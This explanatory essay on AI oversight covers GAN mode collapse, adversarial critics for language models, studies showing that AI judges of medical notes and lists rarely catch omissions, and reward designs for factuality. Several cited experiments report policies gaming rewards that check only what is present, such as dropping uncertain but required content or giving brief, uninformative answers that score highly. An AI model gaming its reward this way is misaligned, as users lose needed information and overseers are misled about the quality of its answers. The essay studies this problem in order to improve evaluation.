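*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a relativistic discriminator should help a GAN cover more modes. An ordinary discriminator can separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary, so the generator can succeed by moving every image just past that boundary wherever it is easiest. A relativistic discriminator compares generated images with particular real ones, which keeps a boundary near each real image. The paper cites a proof that the relativistic loss has no local minima with missing modes, meaning no points where modes are missing and every small change makes the loss worse.

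The proof shows that a route to full coverage exists, but training may not follow it. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, so they added two penalties that keep the discriminator's score from changing steeply around real images and around generated ones.

They then compared the losses on the 1,000 digit combinations, using the same small networks. With both penalties, the networks covered 693 modes under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. Only the loss differed between these runs, so this is good evidence for the relativistic loss. With only the penalty around real images, training failed under either loss. The finished model, R3GAN, also covered all 1,000 modes, while StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, covered 940.

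Relativistic losses are related to packing. *ComGAN* (2023) shows that, in a simplified form of packing, the ideal discriminator adds the scores of two images from the same source. A relativistic discriminator subtracts the score of a generated image from that of a real one.

The relativistic loss is also the standard loss for training a reward model, with the answer people chose in place of the real image and the answer they rejected in place of the generated one. Reward models have therefore compared answers in pairs from the start, but a model usually wrote both answers, so neither is a real sample. The true counterpart of a relativistic GAN is a critic that compares the policy's answers with answers written by people and keeps training as the policy changes.

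Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov built such a critic in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic receives this answer along with an expert's. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. The critic can also declare a tie, in which case both earn a partial reward.

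On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 57.5% accuracy. The best other method without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and reinforcement learning with a checker reached 66.2%. In poetry, GPT-5 chose the RARO model's poem over the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Cai and colleagues found that two lessons from GANs also applied to language models. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers alone instead of in pairs, and to 35.4% when they stopped training the critic on stored answers from earlier in the run, which they had included to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

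Their main results measure quality, so they don't show whether the policy covers the experts' range. In theory, the critic should reward it for doing so. Suppose experts write free verse half the time, the policy almost always writes rhymed verse, and both write equally well. An ideal critic without the tie option would learn to pick the free-verse poem as the expert's when the two poems differ in form, and to guess when they have the same form. A rhymed poem from the policy would then win only when the critic guessed wrong against a rhymed expert poem, which would happen 25% of the time. A free-verse poem from the policy would win 75% of the time, because it would beat every rhymed expert poem and half of the free-verse ones. A fixed reward model that rated both forms equally would give free verse no advantage.

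As with group rewards, though, the policy has to write some free verse before it can benefit.

### Anticipating the discriminator

Unrolling let Metz and colleagues' generator cover all eight clusters. At each step, the program simulates several discriminator updates and computes the generator's loss against the updated discriminator. It then backpropagates that loss through the simulated updates to adjust the generator. The generator gains little by moving all its outputs to one mode, because the simulated updates have already lowered the discriminator's scores there.

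Lin and colleagues compared unrolling with packing and minibatch discrimination on the 1,000 combinations of digits. The table shows the average number of modes covered when the discriminator was a quarter or half the size of the generator.

| Method | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 |
| Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
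| Ordinary GAN, Lin and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of two | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of four | 667 | 820 |

The comparison slightly favours packing, because Lin and colleagues took the figures for unrolling from the original experiments and trained their own models five times as long. Longer training doesn't explain the gain from packing, however, since they trained their ordinary GAN for just as long.

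The table also shows that the baseline varies with the set-up. Ordinary GANs covered between 31 and 628 modes, and Che and colleagues' covered about 800 to 900 on their own version of the task. Mode counts are therefore comparable only within one experiment.

Unrolling would do nothing in standard RLHF, where the reward model stays fixed and there are no future updates to simulate. It could matter with a critic that keeps training, like the one in RARO. But unrolling needs a gradient from the critic's score back to the output, which text does not allow, and simulating several updates of a large language model at every step would take a lot of compute. Storing old answers, as Cai and colleagues did, can keep the policy from exploiting what the critic has forgotten and takes less compute.

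### Did scale solve the problem?

In the 2022 discussion about AI supervision, gwern questioned whether large GANs still dropped modes. BigGAN is a good test because its developers used unusually large networks and batches. On ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Huang and colleagues report a recall of 0.48 for a deeper version of BigGAN at 64 by 64 pixels. R3GAN reached 0.59, and many diffusion models reached about 0.63. Scale therefore did not close the gap in coverage between GANs and diffusion models, although the best GANs now come close.

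The recall measure can fall short of 1 even for two identical distributions, so these figures don't mean that diffusion models miss 37% of the data. They are more useful for comparing models on the same dataset. R3GAN also had higher recall than earlier GANs on two other datasets, scoring 0.57 against StyleGAN-XL's 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 against StyleGAN2's 0.43 on photographs of faces.

The evidence that larger discriminators help is mixed. Doubling the discriminator's size greatly increased coverage in Metz and colleagues' experiment, but Lin and colleagues varied the number of parameters tenfold and saw little effect on their 25 clusters. Large batches alone didn't help in Yazici and colleagues' experiment.

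Few of the other repairs have strong results on large, varied datasets. Lin and colleagues tested packing on digits, faces and clusters of points. The StyleGAN models use a simplified form of minibatch discrimination, but in an earlier GAN this raised coverage of the digit combinations only from 857 to 881. Huang and colleagues removed it from R3GAN. The relativistic loss has the best record, with good recall on ImageNet at low resolution, but Huang and colleagues have not tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on generating images from text.

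Scale has not solved the problem for language models either, as GPT-5.6 Sol's narrow range of Python solutions showed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the larger Llama model gave fewer distinct answers than the smaller one even before they trained it, though the two came from different releases. Sampling larger groups of answers during training would help somewhat. With 256 answers instead of 16, a poem that the policy writes once in 10,000 tries would appear in about one group in 40 instead of one in 625, but each group would take 16 times as much compute to generate.

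Much of the field stopped trying to repair GANs and moved to diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. Every training image contributes to its loss, so a model that ignores some kinds of image does badly on those images. Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they typically run their network tens or hundreds of times to make one picture, while a GAN runs its network once.

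Language-model developers have moved in the opposite direction, starting with a loss computed on real text, which discourages dropped modes, and then adding a critic because people prefer the resulting answers. They could recover much of the lost variety by returning to the model from before preference training, but Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of stories suggests that the answers would be worse.

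## Do AI judges notice what is missing from a single answer?

A judge that has both the transcript and the medical note could find an omission, such as the missing penicillin allergy, by comparing the two. But AI judges miss most of these omissions when developers only ask them to assess the whole note.

The judge has enough information to notice what is missing, so its failure to do so must come from how it uses that information. The lack of information that causes dropped modes in GANs can't explain it.

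### Removing one fact from a medical note

To measure how often judges miss omissions, researchers need notes that are known to lack a specific fact. Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations as examples of complete notes. An automated audit compared 98 of these notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind.

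They built a benchmark from corrected notes instead:

1. A language model listed the medically important facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three other models checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the note, which gave them a "clean" version.
3. They made flawed copies of the clean note, each with one fact removed, added or altered.
4. A panel of models from different families checked the removals, and the researchers discarded any that failed.

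To test the first step, they ran it on consultations for which people had already written down 650 facts. It recovered 646 of them.

Removing a fact was difficult because medical notes often repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts at complete removal failed the panel's check. The benchmark therefore includes partial removals. Of the 293 omissions in the main evaluation, 150 were complete, 86 left a fragment of the original statement, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The evaluation also included 202 commissions and 112 clean notes.

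### Ranking two notes and flagging one

Fox and colleagues evaluated the judges in two ways. In the paired test, the judge scores a flawed note and its clean version separately. The result is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. This shows whether an omission affects the judge's score at all.

In practice, a judge never has a clean version of the same note for comparison, so in the other test it sees one note at a time. The test compares the share of flawed notes that the judge flags with the share of clean notes that it flags (the false-alarm rate). By the study's standard, detection is usable only if the first share clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

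The main experiment used one GPT-family model with eight designs. The designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired test, commissions | Paired test, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
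|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
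| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four judges were not told to look for omissions, so their results near 0.5 are weak evidence of what they could find. The last four were told to, but still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions. When the judge gave a single score for accuracy and completeness, the complete and incomplete notes tied in 63% of the omission pairs.

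None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The two that flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about 32% of the clean ones. Moving the threshold didn't help the others, because their scores for the two groups of notes overlapped almost entirely.

The best design did somewhat better on serious omissions, scoring 0.683 when the missing fact was critical to the patient's care and 0.568 when it was peripheral. The score depended more on how much of the fact remained in the note. It was 0.690 when the fact was removed completely, 0.607 when a fragment remained, and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere.

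Excluding the 57 pairs whose notes contain a restatement makes little difference to the main result, raising the best design's average only from 0.634 to 0.66. Those notes could be considered complete, in which case the judge was right to pass them. Fox and colleagues reply that the restatement was nearly always under a different heading, where a clinician looking in the proper place could miss it.

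The finding for commissions is supported by a separate set of physician-labelled texts, on which the same design scored 0.827, lower than on the benchmark but far above chance. No independent labels confirm the omissions. Clinicians might consider some of the removed facts unnecessary, although that is unlikely for the ones graded critical.

### Wording, voting and automatic prompt search

The table shows that adding a completeness instruction to a yes/no judge mostly makes it flag more notes of every kind. Fox and colleagues confirmed this on the physician-labelled texts, which contain wrong statements but no planted omissions. The instruction did not make the judge better at telling flawed texts from error-free ones. It raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of error-free texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%.

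The researchers also tested a judge that they use in production, with a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. It flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting the statement lowered this to 13.1%, while telling the judge to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three cases, so the explicit instruction made the judge better at detecting omissions, but it still missed about three out of four.

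Asking the judge eight times and combining the scores raised the paired result by at most about 0.05. Combining scores reduces random variation, but it can't help much if the judge overlooks the same fact each time.

They also tried GEPA, a program that uses a language model to rewrite a judge's prompt based on the judge's mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. On consultations not used in the search, the best rewrite of the strongest design improved the paired result by only 0.004. One search found a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check each one, but this worked only when the judge was allowed to reason.

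### Reasoning and a second model

That exception points to the study's main limit, which is that the judges in the main experiment gave short answers without reasoning first, to match the budgets of cheap production systems. When Fox and colleagues allowed extensive reasoning, the design that gives one score for accuracy and completeness improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of 131 omissions. A handwritten prompt with eight worked examples barely improved, from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also helped with commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions remained.

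The choice of model also mattered. The table compares two models using the same threshold and the same prompt, which asked for a single score for accuracy and completeness.

| Share of notes flagged | GPT-family judge | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| Missing fact | 4.7% | 19.9% |
| Clean notes | 5.7% | 2.1% |

The Gemini judge clearly detected some omissions, though it caught commissions more than four times as often. It could not run with reasoning turned off, so part of its advantage may come from reasoning.

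Flagging every note that the Gemini judge scored below a perfect 10 caught 44.9% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. That is within the study's 10% limit, so a plain prompt can give usable detection with some models. However, the researchers found this threshold from the scores on the same notes, and they have no evidence that it would work on others.

Fox and colleagues also ran the best of the eight designs on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of the 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing. Unlike the notes with one planted fault, many of the 87 had other faults as well, so the judge may have flagged some of them for a different reason.

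### Judging completeness without a source

When a patient asks a chatbot a medical question, no transcript establishes what the answer should contain, so a judge has less to check the answer against. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as judges of such answers. In one dataset, clinicians had marked omissions in 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. In the other, clinicians had written lists of required points for 1,281 conversations, and GPT-4.1 had checked the answers against those lists.

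The judges rated completeness on scales or with checklists. DeLucia and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen incomplete answer scored worse than a randomly chosen complete one. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers excluded one set-up in which the judge used the same checklists that had produced the labels. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

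Worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information mostly changed how often the judges called an answer incomplete. On the larger dataset, GPT-5 Mini caught 57% of the incomplete answers, up from 39%, but its score for distinguishing them from complete ones fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama 3.3 improved on that measure, from 0.53 to 0.63, so its change went beyond calling more answers incomplete.

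Even when the clinician and the judge both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge asked for warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. A chatbot that followed the judge's advice would have added text without including the warning the clinician wanted.

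At least half of the judges' false alarms concerned points that the clinicians considered non-essential, so part of the disagreement is about how complete an answer should be. Clinicians might disagree with each other about this too. The study also does not compare omissions with wrong statements, so it shows that these judges assess completeness poorly, but not that they are worse at it than at finding errors.

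### Finding missing entries in a list

Lists make the comparison cleaner, because an entry either belongs or doesn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave language models 240 lists from the dictionary database WordNet, each made up of English words that can express a given meaning. Each list appeared in three versions: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. The models had to name any words they would remove or add.

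| Reviewer | Planted wrong words found | Removed words found | Words added to each correct list, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. They added words even to correct lists, about one per list, but they rarely added the missing ones to incomplete lists. The largest model found more of the missing words by suggesting far more words overall. Some of its suggestions may have been synonyms that WordNet lacks.

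To rule out disputes about synonyms, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with lists that have a definite answer. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. Every missing word was therefore among the 15 it received. It found 94.3% of the planted wrong words and 63.6% of the missing ones.

That looks much better, but GPT-5.1 also removed words from 64.0% of the correct lists and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction is rough, because any unnecessary change to a correct list counts as a false alarm, while only the planted words count as finds. But it treats additions and removals the same way, so the difference between them is still informative.

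Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how a reviewer finds each kind of error. A wrong entry is already on the list, so the reviewer only needs to judge whether it belongs, but the reviewer has to think of a missing entry before judging it. Suppose two possible answer keys agree on every word the reviewer considers but differ on a word it never considers. Its checks would give the same results for both keys, so it couldn't tell whether the list was complete, even if it judged each word perfectly. To tell, it would have to check every possible word or know how many there should be.

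So if reviewers only remove wrong entries, each round of review can raise the list's precision but leaves its recall unchanged.

### Comparing two texts line by line

The argument is weaker when the judge has a source, because the source contains the facts that might be missing. In principle, a judge could go through the transcript and check whether each fact appears in the note. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of this task. A model received a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly.

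None of the 14 language models tested could reliably identify the missing lines. They were scored on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.2, the highest score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6, both with reasoning turned on. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. In a version of the test that varied the number of deletions, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a bad sign for oversight, since a good answer may lack only one important point.

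Fu and colleagues then inserted lines instead of deleting them. Three models scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and such lines stand out in computer code even to someone who hasn't seen the original. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much easier insertions are to spot than deletions. The medical benchmark is a fairer comparison because its added facts were plausible.

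Newer results show that models can overcome much of the difficulty. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposes a standard format for describing machine-learning evaluations so that others can repeat them. To test the format, it re-ran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, using one evaluation program rebuilt from the original paper and another from a description in the new format.

| Documents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, original test | Claude 4 Sonnet, program from the paper | Claude 4 Sonnet, program from the description |
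|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Number sequences | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes | 40.0 | 44.7 | 23.4 |

Claude 4 Sonnet nearly solved two of the three kinds of document, and much stronger models have appeared since its release in 2025. Its low scores on code are hard to interpret because they evidently depend a great deal on how the evaluation is set up. The same model scored almost twice as high with one program as with the other, mainly because the lower-scoring run produced more than twice as many lines that weren't missing.

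Finding deleted lines in a poem is also easier than finding omissions in a medical note. Every missing line is an error, and the remaining lines match the original word for word. A note paraphrases the transcript and should leave much of it out, so a model that scores high on poems may still be unable to judge whether a note is complete.

### Does attention explain the failure?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer gives each piece of text a "key". To process the next piece, it uses attention, which compares a query with the keys of the earlier text and draws most on the text whose keys match best. Attention can find an inserted line by its keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys at the place where it was removed.

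To test the idea, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

The markers made a large difference. They give attention something to find, but they also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help a person or almost any other kind of system. The experiment therefore shows that locating the gaps is a large part of the difficulty, but not that attention is the reason.

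Other evidence suggests that attention isn't a fundamental obstacle. The model also receives the original document, where the deleted line still has keys, so it can find the gap by checking the original line by line. Claude 4 Sonnet's results on poems show that a model can do the task without markers. Fox and colleagues found that judges do much better on medical notes when another model first lists the facts and the judge then checks whether each one is present. A transformer can evidently recognize that a particular fact is absent once it is asked about it.

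The judges' main weakness therefore seems to be in searching for omissions. When a judge reads a wrong statement in the note, it can look for support in the transcript. But nothing in the note prompts it to check for the allergy, so it has to start from the transcript, pick out the allergy from everything else the patient said, and then look for it in the note. A judge that reads the note and gives an overall score may never do this.

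Even when a judge notices that something is missing from the note, it still has to decide whether that matters, whereas an invented finding is always a fault. This would make omissions harder to judge than invented findings for human readers too. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the judges also missed many facts that were critical to the patient's care.

### Do people have the same difficulty?

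The limited evidence suggests that people don't miss omissions more often than other errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

The Gemini judge caught 20% of the omissions in the medical notes with few false alarms. The physicians' rate was not much higher, so they weren't good at finding omissions either. The larger difference was on commissions, where the Gemini judge caught 91%. AI judges may therefore do worse on omissions than on commissions as much because they are good at checking what is written as because they are unusually bad at noticing what is missing. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the physicians and the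 judges had different tasks and the physicians didn't have the source documents.

People seem to find more omissions when they have the source. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who could consult the source found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 62% on average, with individual results from 42% to 92%, but missing words are easier to find because the surrounding sentence often reveals the gap. A direct comparison would require people and AI judges to review the same notes under the same conditions.

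The argument from search applies to people too, since a physician also has to think of a missing fact before checking for it. Physicians may do this from habit, because they are trained to ask routinely about allergies, current medication and warning signs. An AI judge was trained on text that covers the same questions, but it may not go through them unless instructed to.

### From AI judges to reward models

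These results for AI judges may not carry over to reward models, which could be better or worse at noticing omissions. The experiments tested language models that follow written instructions. A reward model can't be told to look for omissions, because it learns what to score from people's comparisons. If the people making those comparisons catch as few omissions as the physicians did, many of the comparisons will include no penalty for leaving something out.

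The paired test would work unchanged on a reward model, since it needs only two scores. A researcher could score a complete answer, delete one important fact and score the answer again. The test would need a control, because a reward model that favours long answers would lower the score after any deletion. Deleting an unimportant sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the drop came from the missing fact rather than the shorter answer.

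## What does a policy learn from a reward that checks only what is present?

A policy trained on a reward that checks only what is present can learn to leave out whatever it is unsure of, because false statements lower the reward but omissions don't. In several experiments, this kind of training made answers more accurate but less complete. The size of the effect depends on the reward formula, and some formulas reverse it.

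### Why saying less can pay

Suppose each claim a chatbot makes is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An answer earns a reward of 1 if all its claims are true and 0 otherwise, so an answer with n claims earns 0.9ⁿ on average.

| Claims in the answer | Average reward | True claims, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 9.0 |

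Most users would get more from the ten-claim answer, but the one-claim answer earns over two and a half times the reward.

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves toward short answers. If the policy can't tell which of its claims are true, it can only choose how many to make. For the best policy, the gap of 0.55 in average reward multiplies the odds of making one claim rather than ten by exp(0.55/β), which is 1.7 when β is 1 and about 60,000 when β is 0.05.

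Rewarding the share of claims that are true removes the pressure in this example, because answers of every length average 0.9. But real claims differ in how certain they are. If a policy can make three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, an answer with all three averages 0.83, while an answer with only the most certain one averages 0.99.

A judge that looks for omissions but misses most of them creates a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose it flags 91% of wrong statements and 20% of missing facts, as the Gemini judge did with medical notes. The policy would get fewer flags on average by leaving out any required fact that it had more than a 22% chance of getting wrong. If the judge caught wrong statements and missing facts equally often, leaving out a required fact would never reduce the expected number of flags.

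### Rewarding truth, coverage or both

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and varied only the reward. They used 4,000 prompts, each with a rubric of required and optional points. Half came with a document to answer from and were drawn from the training data of *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which had reported a trade-off between detail and accuracy. The other half were requests people had sent to chatbots.

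The rewards combined four quantities:

- G, for grounding, is 1 if an AI judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- C, for coverage, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. Optional points add up to 0.2 more, but only once the answer covers all the required ones.
- F is the number of supported sentences.
- P is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one the model wrote before training, and 0 otherwise.

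Wang and colleagues tested the models on 256 questions from each of four benchmarks. When they rewarded only G, the share of Qwen's answers that were fully grounded rose from 0.214 to 0.412, but average coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. For the DeepSeek model, grounding rose from 0.206 to 0.496 and coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.223. (The paper's summary table gives 0.512 and 0.163 for this model, but two of its rows appear to be swapped, because the separate benchmark results average to the figures given here.) When they rewarded only C, coverage rose to 0.546 for Qwen and 0.528 for DeepSeek, while grounding fell to 0.097 and 0.149.

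The trained models might have said even less without a penalty for very short answers. The researchers added it because, in early runs with the grounding reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

But the average makes the effect on Qwen look larger than it is. About 70% of its fall in coverage comes from one benchmark, where the model writes biographies with no source provided. Coverage there fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the fall isn't specific to the grounding reward. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen's average coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

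FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which every question comes with a document, gives a cleaner comparison. The table averages the verdicts of two AI judges.

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: factual sentences | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| G | 0.81 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 7.4 |
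| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 P | 0.71 | 0.55 | 8.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 0.61 | 0.72 | 13.8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 P | 0.58 | 0.75 | 15.4 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 13.7 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.85 | 28.4 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 32.2 |

With the grounding reward alone, both models wrote less than half as many factual sentences as before training and covered about 30% less of the rubric. Both rewards that combined grounding with coverage improved both measures over the untrained models. For the DeepSeek model, adding coverage to the reward did not reduce grounding, so a policy given the facts doesn't always have to trade accuracy for completeness.

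The earlier example shows why the combination helps. Suppose the rubric has ten required points, and the judge counts a point as covered even if the claim about it is wrong. Under 0.5 G + 0.5 C, an answer with one claim earns 0.49 on average, and an answer with all ten earns 0.57. But G is all or nothing, so after the first unsupported sentence, further ones don't lower the reward. Each additional rubric point still raises it. This may partly explain why Qwen's grounding improved less under the combined rewards.

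The gains in coverage are partly circular, because training and testing used the same instructions for the judge and rubrics made in the same way. The researchers therefore also used CL-bench, which comes with its own checklists. Qwen solved 12.6% of the benchmark's tasks before training, 9.0% after training on G alone, and 13.6% after training with the reward that combined G, C and P. The DeepSeek model solved 6.4% before training, at most 2.5% after training with either of the two rewards that lacked C, and 9.5% with the three-part reward.

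The tendency to say less also seems to carry over to tasks with few facts to check. In creative writing, training on G alone lowered Qwen's win rate against another model from 20.8% to 10.8%, while training on C alone raised it to 37.6%.

### Why rewarding detail did not restore the missing content

The term 0.1 log(1 + F) rewards every supported sentence, but not enough to offset the risk of adding one. In the example, G and this term together average 0.96 for an answer with one claim and 0.58 for an answer with ten. The term also gives a true sentence the same reward whether or not the user needed it.

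On FACTS Grounding, adding detail and preference to the grounding reward recovered about 70% of the coverage that Qwen had lost. The DeepSeek model wrote as many factual sentences as it did with the grounding reward alone, but its coverage fell from 0.42 to 0.32. So the number of factual sentences was a poor guide to whether the answer contained the required points.

Wang and colleagues adapted this reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web pages. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. T is the total number of claims, and F is the number supported. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

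| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| F/(T + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.01 log(1 + F) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.1 P | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the detail reward, answers had more true claims and a larger share of their claims were true, but they won comparisons less often. The model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the preference term P fixed much of this. But P is a single judgment of the whole answer, so it doesn't show which point is missing.

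### Do rewards for truth always shorten answers?

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding only factual precision leads to much shorter answers, yet in their table the number of supported claims rose under that reward. This is probably because their formula also favours saying more. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus 1, which avoids dividing by zero, so an answer with one claim, if supported, earns 1/2, while an answer with ten supported claims and no others earns 10/11.

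They did find a loss of detail when they selected answers by precision alone. For each training prompt, they took the most precise of ten answers and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Precision rose by 10.9 percentage points, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

A reward based on the average truth of an answer's claims has no such correction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train Qwen2.5-14B. On LongWiki, whose questions call for long factual answers, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Recall here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. It rose slightly on two other benchmarks.

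Rewarding the model only for correctly stating facts on a checklist instead gave a recall of 0.678 and a precision of 0.424 on LongWiki. Combining the two rewards gave a recall of 0.681 and a precision of 0.552, both better than before training. The checklists contained only verified facts that the original model had stated in one of eight sampled answers, so the reward could not encourage the model to include a fact that was missing from all eight.

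The best evidence that a strict reward for truth need not remove much correct content comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). The reward was 1 if an AI judge found no contradiction between the answer and web documents, and 0 otherwise. After training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had removed mostly false claims, so unlike the policy in the example, it could evidently distinguish its doubtful claims from the rest to some extent.

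Counting correct claims doesn't show whether the most important ones remained, but short questions with a single answer avoid that problem. On these questions, the reward was also 1 for "I don't know". On one set about little-known subjects, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, a trade many users would accept.

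This good result depended on keeping the policy close to the original model. In one set of runs with a KL weight of 0.001, the policy gave brief, uninformative answers that earned high rewards. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

### Summaries and translations

A summary can be entirely faithful to a document and still leave out the main point, so summarization researchers recognized early that a reward for accuracy was not enough. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used one reward for summaries that followed logically from the document and another for including its key phrases. They adjusted the first reward for length, presumably because a very short summary is easy to support.

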